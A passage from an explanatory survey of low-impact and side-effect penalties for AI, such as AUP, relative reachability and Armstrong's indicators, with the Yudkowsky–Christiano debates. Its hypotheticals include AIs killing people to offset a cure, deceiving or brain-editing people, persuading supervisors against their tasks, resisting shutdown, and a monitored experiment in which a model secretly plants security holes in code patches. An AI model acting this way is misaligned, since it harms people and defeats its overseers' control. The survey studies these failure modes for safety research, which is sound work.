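| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |

A simpler penalty on every cell that differed from the start caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks where little moved by itself. But in the task where new cells appeared at random, the AI usually earned no reward under the simpler penalty. This is the best evidence that an option measure, unlike a plain measure of change, can let the AI work in a world that keeps changing.

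Turner and colleagues prove a bound that partly explains this. If the AI can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, moving between them changes its prospects on any goal by at most a fraction 1 − γ^k of the maximum. With the γ of 0.97 used in SafeLife, this limit is 6% for a change the AI can undo in two steps and 95% for one that takes 100 steps to undo. The AI could therefore push crates around almost freely.

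The success of a single random goal is harder to explain. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve. If so, using more goals should work at least as well, but performance was poor with more than two. The results also depended on which levels were used, and the AIs were tested mostly on the levels they had trained on. In a separate series of runs on the first task, AUP with the same settings caused just over half of PPO's side effects instead of 28%. With a much larger λ, the AI stopped moving.

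*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) turned the penalty into a reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. This gives the choice of goals a clearer meaning, since they represent tasks someone may want done.

### AUP with current language models

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, carried AUP over to language models in May 2026. Working out how well a model could achieve each of many goals is impractical in an open setting, so they replace those estimates with ratings from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller models:

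Δ(s, a) = sum over i of |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

Here q_i(s, a) is the rating that overseer i gives to action a, and a₀ is a cautious default action. The system picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the main model's own score.

The weight λ now changes after each action. The system learns how much harm the action did, a number ℓ from 0 to 1, and adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where α is the harm rate the designers will tolerate and η is a step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action (ℓ = 1) raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one (ℓ = 0) lowers it by 0.015, so λ stays level on average when one action in twenty is harmful.

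This gives a guarantee that AUP lacked. Assume that the default action is harmless and that every other action differs from it in at least one overseer's rating. Above some weight λ̄, the system then always chooses the default, so λ can never climb more than one step past λ̄. It follows that the average harm over the first T actions is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

where λ₀ is the starting weight. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it can be loose early on. If λ̄ were 1, λ₀ were 0 and η were 0.1, the average could exceed the target by 11 percentage points after 100 actions and by 1.1 points after 1,000.

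The main experiment used 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, with different amounts of effort, and the least thorough patch was the default. For about half the issues, Sonnet was secretly instructed to insert a security hole in the most thorough patch and make it look like an ordinary coding choice. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated every patch. Each copy saw only the issue, the patch and four random files.

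| Setting | Patches with a planted hole | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system came close to its targets, mostly because of the feedback rule. Without any overseers, a random choice between the default and the most thorough patch would bring planted holes down to 5% if it picked the thorough patch one time in 11. It would solve about 13.5% of the issues, compared with the 14.3% measured. At the 25% setting, it would solve 18.5%, compared with 19.7% measured. The overseers added roughly one percentage point of solved issues at best.

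The feedback rule works only if someone learns after each patch whether it contained a hole. The researchers knew this because they had the holes inserted deliberately. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee still holds with random errors and bounded delays in this feedback, but they acknowledge that real feedback may be sparse or come from an unreliable judge. The adjustment is useful when conditions change. In a run where the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80%, the system with a 5% target let through 6.1%, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

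The overseers seem to have contributed more in text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical choices. In one game, a player with no oversight had a violation rate of 30% and scored 435 points. With a target rate of 10%, the player had a rate of 8.2% and scored 332. Always taking the least unethical option scored 250, so choosing at random between that option and the unsupervised player's choice would score around 300 at the same violation rate. But the scores varied a good deal over the ten runs.

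A small gridworld allowed a direct comparison with the original AUP. The AI crossed a grid where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and the overseers were true AUP estimates for eight goals, one for each species. At nearly the same rate of harmful steps, about 23%, the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for a fixed weight. In a short winter run, the adjustable version explored almost twice as many squares as the fixed one and did nearly three times as much harm. Each harmless step lowers the weight λ, so a quiet period makes the AI less careful. The method suits frequent small harms, but a 1% target would tolerate three disasters in 300 actions, and Overman and Bayati say the method is a poor fit for extremely rare catastrophes.

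In the coding test, the overseers judged whether a patch looked suspicious, and nobody measured what the AI could still do afterwards. The experiment supports AUP's way of adding up many weak signals, but it doesn't show whether preserving an AI's ability to achieve random goals would also preserve its ability to achieve the right goal outside a simulation.

### Undoing what software agents do

Other recent work on AI agents still considers reversibility but no longer counts all states. *POLAR* (2026) searches for tool calls that would undo what an agent has just done. An exact inverse gets the most credit, a call that only compensates for the action gets less, and an effect outside the system gets none. In a simulation in *CASEL* (2026), focusing checks on risky steps that are hard to reverse roughly halved severe side effects compared with focusing on the steps where the agent was least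 certain.

Current models do not reliably take this kind of care unprompted. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on tasks where it was unclear whether a failed tool call had already taken effect. The models were no more careful about repeating an irreversible action, such as sending an email, than a reversible one.

Whether an action is reversible also depends on what the state records. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) includes a task in which an agent needs a board's approval before it changes a system. If it goes ahead without approval, it can reset the field it changed, but this does not undo the breach. Relative reachability would miss the breach if its states recorded only the field's current value.

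### Limits that the option measures share

Lindner and colleagues identify several problems that a better choice between states and goals would not solve. One is that many real environments are chaotic, so the world after any action soon looks very different from how it would have looked if the AI had done nothing. Every action then receives a heavy penalty and the AI does nothing, unless the designers lower the penalty's weight so far that it no longer prevents real side effects. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of single courses of events, as Armstrong and Levinstein do with indicators, but knew of no side-effect penalty that had implemented this.

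The size of a side effect also doesn't determine how harmful it is. In their example, an AI running a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen, and no choice of penalty weight corrects this. AUP could in principle distinguish the two through its goals, but somebody would have to write goals that reflect what people value, which impact measures were supposed to avoid.

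The stepwise baseline also has a drawback. Suppose an AI opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the AI closes the door behind it. The AI is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, because the simulation assumes that it will then stand idle. Closing the door does not cancel the penalty. The same assumption distorts other plans, such as jumping, because the simulation assumes that the AI will do nothing to land.

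Schimpf and Fluri add in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that the AI has to learn the estimates both measures use before either can protect anything. If it learns them in the real world, there is no protection at first, and if it learns them in a simulation, the estimates may be wrong in the real world.

### Four cases compared

The table applies the three approaches to the same four events. The indicator approach uses the inaction baseline. Relative reachability and AUP use the stepwise inaction baseline, with the effects of acting and not acting both projected forward.

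| | Indicators | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What designers must supply | A list of indicators | A description of every state | A set of goals |
| A broken vase on no list | No penalty | Penalty, if the states record the vase | Penalty, if it affects any of the goals |
| A price spike that fades | Penalty, if a reading falls within the spike | Little or none | Little or none |
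| Quiet access to many computers | Penalty only if a listed indicator should change | None | Large penalty |
| A cure that lowers deaths | Same penalty as for an equal rise in deaths | Little or none | Penalty for the gain |

The vase example is the strongest case for protecting options. Even there, relative reachability penalizes burning a piece of scrap paper as much as breaking the vase, because both put the same number of states out of reach. Only weighting the states could make the penalties differ.

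Indicators handle the price spike better than option measures do. Once prices are back to normal, the AI can reach nearly everything it could reach before, although some families may have gone without food in the meantime. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) likewise points out that a software agent's action may do serious harm even if someone can later compensate for it. An option measure would register lasting damage to people's health or savings only if its states or goals included them.

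AUP is strongest at penalizing access to computers. Extra computing power improves an AI's prospects on almost any goal, so the penalty applies before the AI has used any of it. Relative reachability ignores the access because it counts only lost options. Indicators such as electricity use would reveal the access only if the AI planned to use the machines heavily enough to change the forecast.

The same choice works against AUP when the AI releases a cure. The cure keeps 20,000 people alive, which makes any goal that involves them easier to achieve, and AUP, like a deaths indicator, ignores the direction of the change. Relative reachability treats saving people and killing them very differently, because only killing them makes every state in which they are alive unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge the general trade-off that penalising gains can hinder desirable change more than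 penalising losses does.

Both option measures directly protect only the AI's options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this criticism of AUP and the future-tasks method. If an AI locks people in a building and can unlock the doors at any time, the people lose most of their options while the AI loses almost none.

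## The objection that an AI would take control of the world to keep the indicators still

An AI could keep figures about people very steady by locking them in a building, and sceptics expect an AI bound by indicators to seek that kind of control on a much larger scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this objection in 2012, in the discussion under Armstrong's list of measurements. Anything an AI does causes small disturbances in the world, and some of them grow until they move the indicators. The AI then has a reason to reduce the resulting penalty, and more power lets it reduce the penalty further. Yudkowsky expected it to deploy microscopic machines on a massive scale to cancel the disturbances and force the indicators back on course. He didn't think weighting the indicators differently would help.

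He later set out the problems at length in *Low impact*, an article for the website Arbital. He thinks having few side effects may be a much simpler idea than avoiding bad ones, and he counts Armstrong's suggestions as progress, although critics had faulted most of them. But he worries that, under a simple definition, impact may be lowest in a strange and dangerous outcome, such as a universe in which nothing moves.

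### Cancelling a cure

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was. Suppose a city would have 1,000 deaths next year without the AI, and a cure would prevent 150 of them. Releasing the cure earns a task score of 1, and the AI loses μ for each death above or below 1,000.

| Plan | Deaths | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 |
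| Release the cure | 850 | 1 − 150μ |
| Release the cure and cause 150 other deaths | 1,000 | 1 − c |

Here c is the amount the killing subtracts from the plan's value to the AI, including effort, the risk of failure and any disturbance to other indicators. The AI prefers releasing the cure and killing 150 people to releasing the cure alone whenever c is below 150μ. With μ at 0.002, releasing the cure alone is worth 0.7, so the AI also kills if c is below 0.3. With μ at 0.01, releasing the cure alone is worth −0.5, which is worse than doing nothing. The AI then releases the cure and kills 150 people if c is below 1, and otherwise does nothing. Designers who raise μ out of caution may therefore rule out the plan they wanted and still allow the one that kills people.

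Other indicators help because killing people disturbs them too. We can split c into the effort e and a penalty μd, where d is the extra deviation in the other indicators, on the same scale as deaths. The AI now kills only if e is less than μ(150 − d), so once d reaches 150, no value of μ makes the killing worthwhile. Shooting 150 people would probably disturb police, hospital and insurance figures that much, but delaying the recall of a dangerous heater might not. Adding indicators first rules out the conspicuous ways of offsetting, and a more capable AI will know more of the inconspicuous ones.

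Armstrong's version with cells is stricter. If the number of deaths has a standard deviation of about 30, the forecasts with and without the cure hardly overlap, and the total variation distance between them is about 0.99. Cancelling the change in deaths barely reduces this distance if another indicator still shows the AI's effect, so careless offsetting fails. But with μ above about 1, releasing the cure openly is worse than doing nothing, and the AI can gain only through a near-perfect cover-up.

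An AI could offset its effects without killing anyone. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* describes an AI that paints a car pink. The owner would normally notice and post about it online, changing many computers and people's memories in ways that are hard to reverse. The AI can prevent this by tricking the owner into not noticing the new colour. Yudkowsky adds that a more intelligent AI might edit people's brains for the same purpose. If its work had made a hostile AI less likely, it might set up random generators of hostile AIs to restore the risk.

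Some offsetting is useful, as when an AI closes a door it had to open. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a diagram of causes and effects to separate useful offsetting from harmful offsetting. The AI would leave alone whatever follows from achieving its goal, such as the lower death rate, but could still reverse its other effects, such as the noise from its laboratories. The diagram must be reliable and the task must have a definite end state. Lindner and colleagues leave tasks without one as an open problem.

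A simpler idea is to keep rewarding the AI for as long as the task stays done. If the task is to cure a disease, a reward large enough to stop the AI from undoing the cure might also be large enough to make it ignore harm that the cure causes. The AI would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since shutdown would end the reward.

### Holding the present and holding the course

The incentive to control the world is strongest when the designers hold indicators at their present values. Suppose the city now has 1,000 deaths a year, and a new road-safety scheme unrelated to the AI will prevent 80 of them.

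| | Deaths next year | Distance from the present value (1,000) | Distance from the no-AI value (920) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does nothing | 920 | 80 | 0 |
| AI releases the cure | 770 | 230 | 150 |

If the target is the present value, the AI receives a penalty of 80μ even when it does nothing, so it has a reason to sabotage the road-safety scheme. If it releases the cure, it has a reason to cancel the scheme's effect as well as its own. If the target is the no-AI value, the baseline already includes the scheme, so the AI receives no penalty for doing nothing.

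What the AI keeps fixed also depends on how its designers describe the world. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing. An AI would stop the fan if it had to hold the position of the blades fixed, but would keep it running if it had to hold their speed fixed.

The no-AI baseline still leaves the AI some reason to take control, because it accounts for what other people would have done without the AI but not for how they react to it. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that edits its programmers so that they do exactly what they would have done if it had stayed idle, and another that spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies close to its expected state.

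Exempting people's reactions would create the opposite problem. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* describes an AI whose ideal outcome involves tiny robots that consume the world, although making a tasty sandwich would satisfy it almost as well. If the measure ignores whatever humans do, the AI can talk humans into building the robots. A constraint on indicators compares whole worlds, including people's reactions. It penalises this kind of persuasion if the result shows up in the readings, but it also gives the AI a reason to manage people whose reactions would move a reading.

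### When would taking control pay?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano shared Yudkowsky's pessimism about the proposal but thought this criticism failed. Because the task score is capped at 1 and the AI can always do nothing, it will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. The proposal therefore avoids the takeover problem if taking over the world reliably incurs a penalty of at least 1 and some useful plan still scores above 0.

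In the earlier example with electricity use and a stock index, the modest plan was worth 0.78 when μ was 1. A takeover that guaranteed the full task score would have to keep its penalty below 0.22 to be the better plan. So a large penalty is not enough to make an AI seek power, because the AI must also expect the whole takeover, from its first steps onwards, to disturb the indicators very little.

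Armstrong and Levinstein reply that many varied indicators should catch an AI before it has control. In 2012 Armstrong also wanted the penalty to depend on the largest deviation at any moment, so that an AI that seized power for a week and then restored every reading would still be penalized for that week. One commenter objected that any useful AI will have changed something noticeable in 100 million years, so the penalty would be high whatever it did, and suggested giving later times less weight. But that would also let an AI reduce its penalty by delaying a takeover.

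Christiano's argument fails if the AI incurs a penalty even when it does nothing. Suppose people's reactions to the AI's presence give it a penalty of 0.4, which it could reduce to 0.1 by controlling them. It would then gain 0.3 from control without doing any task. Yudkowsky pointed out that even the radiation from the AI's circuits and the timing of its display have effects that spread. Hiding the AI in a box and ignoring fine detail should remove most of this penalty.

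Armstrong's 2012 design deals with the rest more directly. The AI's only action is to send out the source code of a second AI, and a random event may erase that code on the way. A blank message looks the same whether chance or the AI produced it, so the AI can refuse to act without penalty, provided nobody can inspect its reasoning afterwards. An AI already in the middle of a job, like the one driving on a motorway, does not have this option.

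A penalty with no upper limit causes another problem. If switching the AI on adds a one-in-a-billion chance of a deviation of 10^12 units, and μ is 1, the expected penalty is 1,000. That is far more than the reward for any task, so the AI would work on reducing that chance instead. Yudkowsky once raised this objection to a formula on a whiteboard that divided by a quantity that could come very close to zero. The penalty on cells avoids the problem because R can't exceed 1, but Armstrong's sum of weighted deviations does not.

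Yudkowsky also asked what happens when an AI that only answers questions foresees a side effect of its answer. For example, the answer might lead a researcher to break up with his partner, and the AI might go to extraordinary lengths to reunite them. Christiano proposed applying the penalty only to the next hour. After 30 minutes, the designers destroy everything in the box except the answer, which nobody reads until the hour is over. The AI would be penalized for breaking out during the hour, and it would have no reason to prevent anything that happens later.

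Yudkowsky replied that this arrangement was safe because of the short horizon, the short answer and the destroyed computer, not because it measured impact. Christiano largely accepted this and described his version as a formal way of telling an AI to stay in its box. Armstrong wanted a definition of low impact that would still let an AI perform tasks in the world, and Christiano doubted that anyone could find one. Christiano's argument therefore shows that Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't follow in every case, but not that a low-impact AI can be useful.

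### If the weather changes anyway

Chaos creates a different danger, because a small disturbance to the air can change where hurricanes strike a year later, so nearly anything an AI does will alter the weather. Yudkowsky worries that the AI might then choose the weather it wants without any added penalty. If every plan incurs the maximum penalty, the penalty no longer affects which plan the AI chooses. Testing might not reveal this fault, because a weak AI with a crude model of the world predicts that most of its actions leave most things unchanged. The fault would appear only when the AI became capable enough to predict how far its effects spread.

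Using averages as indicators solves part of this problem. In one test case, an AI has to cool a data centre and can do so normally or by causing an ice age. Both plans displace the molecules of the atmosphere by about the same amount, but only the ice age changes the average temperature. In a harder version, the AI can steer hurricanes into industrial countries to reduce their emissions without changing the worldwide number of hurricanes, so the indicators have to record where hurricanes strike.

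Comparing forecasts makes those local indicators usable. Suppose a hurricane will strike one of ten coasts, each equally likely. An AI that stirs the air by accident may change which coast the hurricane hits, but nobody can predict how, so each coast's forecast probability of being hit stays at 0.1. If the AI instead steers the hurricane towards one coast, that coast's probability rises to 1.

| What the penalty measures | Accidental disturbance | Deliberate steering |
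|---|---|---|
| Chance that the two worlds have different coasts hit | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Difference between the two forecasts | 0 | 0.9 |

The version in the first row permits what Yudkowsky fears, an AI taking control of the world to keep the indicators still. The second version removes that permission, which is why Armstrong insisted on calculating the two probabilities before taking their difference.

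Yudkowsky was not satisfied, because a sufficiently capable AI might trace a small cause to its effect. He imagined that an AI's one-word answer makes somebody sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

Christiano replied that this kind of foresight is extremely hard to achieve in a chaotic system. He compared a hurricane to an event that happens only if an odd number of many tiny events happen. Suppose the AI can predict each of the other tiny events with 90% confidence. If there are ten of them, its own action changes the hurricane's probability by 0.8^10, or about 0.11. If there are a hundred, the change is about two in ten billion. The AI would need nearly perfect knowledge of nearly all the other causes before its own action changed the probability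 much.

That is a good answer for the weather, but some small causes have large effects that an AI could predict through ordinary reasoning. Another commenter in 2012 described an AI that answers whether a certain computer program will ever halt. The AI sees that the program will halt and that this proves a theorem, which leads to new physics and then to a new way of producing energy. Even refusing to answer might reveal that the question is important. The random event that can blank out the answer solves that problem, since nobody could tell why the answer was missing, but it does not help an AI that is supposed to answer.

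In response, Armstrong proposed choosing indicators that small disturbances affect unpredictably and large ones affect predictably. For example, the AI might be able to foresee how news of an AI company's success would move a stock index, but perhaps not how it would change the index's volatility. If the AI could still foresee its effect on one of the chosen indicators, it would do nothing, which is a safe failure. Lindner and colleagues are less optimistic. They point out that chaos may still be visible in coarse features such as the local weather, and that an AI with a better physics engine will foresee more effects and so have more reason to do nothing. Designers would then again be tempted to lower μ until the penalty no longer protects anyone.

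Comparing forecasts may also seem to excuse harm to unknown victims. Yudkowsky asks whether an AI could release poison as long as it didn't know whom it would hurt. If the poison will kill 1,000 people in a country of ten million, each person's risk rises by one in ten thousand, which a measure that checked people one at a time would barely detect. An indicator for total deaths would show the increase if 1,000 extra deaths stood out from normal variation, so this objection is weaker against indicators than against a more detailed description of the world.

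The sources differ on whether an AI has a high impact when it tips an event that could easily have gone either way. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits. They don't want to count this as high impact, since many small things could have swung such a close election. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* is more tentative about excluding such cases, because an AI free to influence many such events could shape important parts of the world.

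Suppose an AI raises its chance of getting its way in each of 1,000 independent decisions from 50% to 51%. On average, it gets its way in ten more decisions. The total variation distance over all the decisions together is about 0.25, so the summed penalty detects the influence. The penalty on the largest difference in any one cell would miss it, as it did with the 40 indicators.

### Comparing each step with doing nothing

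The stepwise inaction baseline stopped offsetting in Krakovna and colleagues' simulated vase test, and it can also stop an AI from offsetting changes in indicators. The AI receives a penalty of 150μ once, for releasing the cure. Killing 150 people later would add another 150μ penalty and lower the total score from 1 − 150μ to at most 1 − 300μ.

But this works only if the cure and the killing are separate steps. If the cure itself also poisoned 150 other people, the forecast of total deaths would be unchanged from the start, and the AI would incur no penalty on the deaths indicator. Yudkowsky describes a similar trick, in which an AI that has to paint cars uses paint containing tiny machines. The machines quietly build a weather-control system so that the AI's later actions will disturb the weather less.

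The stepwise baseline also discourages offsetting that people want, such as an AI correcting its own mistakes. In another test case, an AI has nearly finished building a nuclear power plant that will soon start up, but has not yet added the safety features. If the plant would kill 400 people without them, adding them changes the forecast by 400 deaths and incurs a penalty of 400μ. With a fixed baseline in which nobody built the plant, adding them would bring deaths back to their normal level and reduce the penalty.

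A stepwise baseline also fits badly with a hard constraint. Suppose the AI may change yearly deaths by at most five in each step. After 100 steps it could have changed them by 500 without breaking the limit, because each new baseline includes the effects of everything it did before. A penalty would at least count all 500. In either case, the indicators no longer show how far the world has moved from what it would have been without the AI, which was their purpose as an alarm. The stepwise baseline removes one motive for taking control but makes gradual control harder to detect.

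### Two AIs without impact, and fifty with a little

Even a correct comparison with a world without the AI can give the wrong answer when there is another AI. Armstrong noticed this problem, and Yudkowsky describes a case where two AIs have the same task, and if one fails to act, the other will do all of the work. Suppose the task changes deaths by 150. Each AI calculates that deaths would change by 150 with or without its help, so it considers its own impact to be zero, even though their combined impact is 150.

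An AI might create this situation by building a backup of itself during one task, so that neither copy seems to matter in the next. The designers could require it to count a backup's effects on future tasks. But an AI that minimises its impact across several tasks has a reason to influence which tasks it receives. In one test case, an AI learns in the evening that its supervisor will probably ask for a new ice age the next day, and it can persuade him to ask it to set the table for lunch instead. That might be welcome if the supervisor is reckless, but it is alarming if he represents a group that has agreed on the project, because the AI has then overruled the people in charge of it.

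Armstrong and Levinstein would fix this by making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they do. Each then calculates its impact as if it were alone, so both AIs in the example get 150. This handles the backup AI, but not small effects that add up. Suppose 50 AIs each prevent three deaths in the city, where chance variation is again about 30. Each alone changes the forecast by a total variation distance of only 0.04, but together they prevent 150 deaths and change it by 0.99.

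The same would hold for 50 AIs that each caused three deaths. A limit on their combined impact would prevent this, but somebody would have to divide the allowance among them. Armstrong and Levinstein call their remedy a patch for a particular problem. They warn that people stop patching an idea when they can no longer think of a reason it is unsafe, which may happen before it is safe.

### Defining impact or learning what people object to

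Christiano drew a different lesson from these difficulties in a later exchange with Yudkowsky, which appears under *Low impact*. He suggested that the AI could avoid changing anything that it predicts a person would call problematic to change, so nobody would need to define impact or list forbidden changes. If the AI was bad at predicting people's answers, it would be unsure about many changes and could treat them all with caution.

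Christiano argued that teaching an AI to predict which changes are important should work at least as well as first teaching it to recognise big changes. Suppose 1% of big changes are important. An AI that can recognise a big change but not an important one can still give every big change a 1% chance of being important. A reasonable learner should predict at least that well, and better once it learns more about what people care about. He thought learning had a better record than definitions written by hand and would be easier to fit into existing AI systems. He also doubted low impact would ever have a clean definition.

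Yudkowsky answered that the predictions might not carry over to situations unlike the training examples. Adding a certain pattern of static to a picture can make a neural network misread it, and a learned concept of a problematic change might fail just as strangely once the AI had new options. He also doubted that people could check enough of the doubtful cases. Ten people who each make four detailed checks and 40 quick ones can examine 440 changes a day. If the AI notices a catastrophic change but ranks it 1,000th on the list, nobody will look at it.

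How many important changes the checks find depends heavily on the ranking. With Christiano's 1%, about ten of 1,000 big changes a day would be important. Checking 440 in random order would find only four or five of those, while a good ranking could put all ten at the top. Yudkowsky suspected that any procedure strict enough to catch the disasters would also produce a huge number of false alarms, because a limited AI would not know enough to tell disasters from false alarms. If low impact had a simple core that people understood, they could at least say what the AI had learned and be more confident about how it would behave with new options.

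They disagreed more about how well the designers had to understand the finished AI than about the AI itself. Christiano accepted that it is worth studying which impact measure an AI might learn and how that measure would generalise. He was most concerned about the change from a weak AI with dumb plans to a smarter one whose plans might be partly optimised to look low-impact.

Amodei and colleagues propose a middle course, in which an AI learns a general penalty for side effects by training on many tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but neither should knock over the furniture. Both approaches can also use a plan's impact to decide when to ask a person, instead of forbidding the plan. Yudkowsky suggests showing the operators every large effect of a plan in order of size, and Lindner and colleagues suggest that the AI ask for feedback when the penalty is high.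 Indicators would suit this role because people can read a forecast of deaths or electricity use directly. The AI would then need permission for the cure, and the operators could approve the 150 lives saved without giving the AI any reason to cancel out that effect.

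## How many indicators would be enough

Armstrong and Levinstein expect a takeover plan to become much harder to find as the list of indicators gets longer, because each new yes-or-no indicator doubles the number of cells.

### Why a longer list should help

A simple calculation supports their intuition, although the number of cells doesn't directly measure how hard evasion is. Suppose each indicator independently has a 1% chance of exposing a takeover plan that the AI has tried to disguise. The plan would get past 100 indicators with probability 0.37 and past 1,000 with probability 0.00004, so even very weak indicators would together give strong protection if there were enough of them.

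Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the AI finds a single flaw that lets it defeat every indicator, such as a mistake in how the designers defined the baseline. The probability of evasion then never drops below 5%, however long the list is. The case for a long list therefore depends on the indicators failing for different reasons.

*Chaining the evil genie* (titotal, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more general case for adding many constraints. In a familiar kind of argument, someone proposes a goal for an AI, a critic finds a disastrous loophole, someone closes it, and the critic finds another, until everyone gives up. The post points out that giving up assumes the chance of a takeover stays high no matter how many constraints the designers add. If each new constraint lowers that chance, say from 99% to 90% to 80%, the exchange looks more like debugging.

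The argument is that every AI finds some tasks too hard, and a takeover that obeys the constraints requires more ability than one without them. Designers can therefore keep adding constraints until a takeover that obeys them all is beyond the first powerful AIs. A takeover can remain possible as long as the AI finds some harmless plan more attractive.

The post's example is an AI that may build at most a million paperclips, for under $10,000 and within a year, without causing any death or shortening any group's lives by more than ten years. With only the limit on paperclips, the AI might seize power to be sure of reaching its target. With only the deadline, it might release self-replicating machines that keep working after the year ends. With only the ban on killing, it might put everyone into suspended animation. Together, the limits are meant to rule out all these plans. The ban also counts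 every death the AI causes, so saving five people doesn't make up for killing one. An indicator for total deaths would allow that kind of offsetting, but nobody would have to work out which deaths the AI caused.

One commenter replied that constraints share weaknesses because the same people think of them. If a wall of red bricks has a 50% chance of being breached, adding a second wall of blue bricks doesn't lower the chance to 25%. In response, titotal argued that conquering medieval France in one second, including preparation, would be close to impossible. That is true, but the time limit is a single very strong constraint, so the example better supports another commenter's view that a few well-chosen constraints may work better than many. For indicators, this suggests that variety matters more than number. Adding the rotation of Io to a list of 1,000 prices probably helps more than adding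 another price.

The usual objection to adding constraints one by one is called the nearest unblocked strategy. If designers penalise a bad plan, the AI will probably choose the most similar plan that escapes the penalty, which *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* warns may be just as dangerous. For example, an AI that has to make people happy but can't give them heroin may find another drug. *nearest unblocked* predicts this when the AI chooses plans by their results, there are too many similar plans for anyone to check, and the AI lacks a complete account of what people value. By contrast, banning the centre square in noughts and crosses works because a designer can check the other eight squares.

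A powerful AI bound by indicators would meet all these conditions. But indicators are harder to evade than a ban on heroin, which covers only a method that somebody thought of. An indicator for yearly deaths changes whenever enough people are killed, whatever the method. To evade the whole list, the AI needs a plan that harms only things no indicator tracks.

### What happens to things left off the list

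*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, where people always prefer more of each. The AI's score depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point the AI can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

Their first theorem concerns an AI that keeps raising its score until the world settles into a final state. In that state, every attribute missing from the score is at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the AI could lower it, use the freed resources on an attribute that the score includes, and score higher.

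A second theorem describes when people's loss has no limit. At least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough, and any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad for people. This is typical when each additional unit of an attribute brings people less and less value for the resources it uses.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The value to people is U = A + B + C + D. Limited attention and screen space mean that A² + B² + C² + D² can't exceed 100.

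To see how indicators would affect this system, suppose it starts at A = 2, B = 4, C = 4 and D = 8, no attribute can fall below 0, and the AI maximises A + B.

| What the AI must hold fixed | A | B | C | D | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 18 |
| Diversity and well-being | 3.16 | 3.16 | 4 | 8 | 18.32 |
| Diversity only | 6.48 | 6.48 | 4 | 0 | 16.96 |
| Well-being only | 4.24 | 4.24 | 0 | 8 | 16.49 |
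| Neither | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |

U rises when the AI holds both C and D fixed, but falls by about 1 when it holds only diversity fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the first result in general. If the AI leaves unchanged every attribute its score omits, and the score gives the other attributes the same value people do, then every gain in the score is a real gain.

A longer list reduces the total damage but doesn't protect the attributes it omits. Suppose there are 100 attributes and the AI again maximises A + B, with A starting at 2, B at 4 and each of the other 98 at 5. If the AI holds all 98 fixed, U rises by 0.32. If the list omits one of them, the AI reduces that attribute to 0 and U falls by 1.51. If the list omits ten, U falls by 32.8.

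Real indicators may do better than this, since one indicator can track several things that people value. In the four-attribute example, suppose the AI only has to hold the sum C + D at 12. Its best plan is to make both equal to 6, which allows A + B to reach 7.48 and U to reach 19.48. This beats holding C and D fixed separately, but only because the indicator weights them as people do. If people valued D twice as much, U would start at 26 and the same plan would lower it to 25.48, while holding C and D fixed separately would raise it to 26.32.

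Capping a low-impact AI's task score also weakens the result, because both theorems assume that the score always increases with the attributes it covers. Suppose the AI gains nothing once A + B reaches 7. One plan reaches 7 by lowering well-being from 8 to about 7.7, and U rises to 18.7. Another plan also reaches 7 but leaves C and D at 0, so U is only 7. With the cap, the AI has no reason to prefer the second plan, but it could still choose it. A penalty on anything that the second plan disturbs more than the first would make the AI choose the first.

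Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see their work as support for limiting an AI's impact, citing Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty as one attempt. But they warn that it is hard to make an AI avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Their result shows what designers would gain from such an AI, but not how many measurements they would need. Even with such an AI, their model guarantees the best possible outcome only if people also keep updating the AI's score.

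### What happens to the penalty as the list grows

Even a complete list of indicators is useless if the penalty doesn't distinguish good plans from bad ones. With a long list, Armstrong and Levinstein's R, the largest change in any one cell's probability, can be close to 0 even for a plan that transforms the world, as in the earlier example with 40 indicators. The total variation distance, which is based on the sum of the changes across all cells, can be large even for a plan that barely changes each indicator. The table shows both measures for independent yes-or-no indicators when the AI raises the probability of "yes" on each from 0.50 to 0.51.

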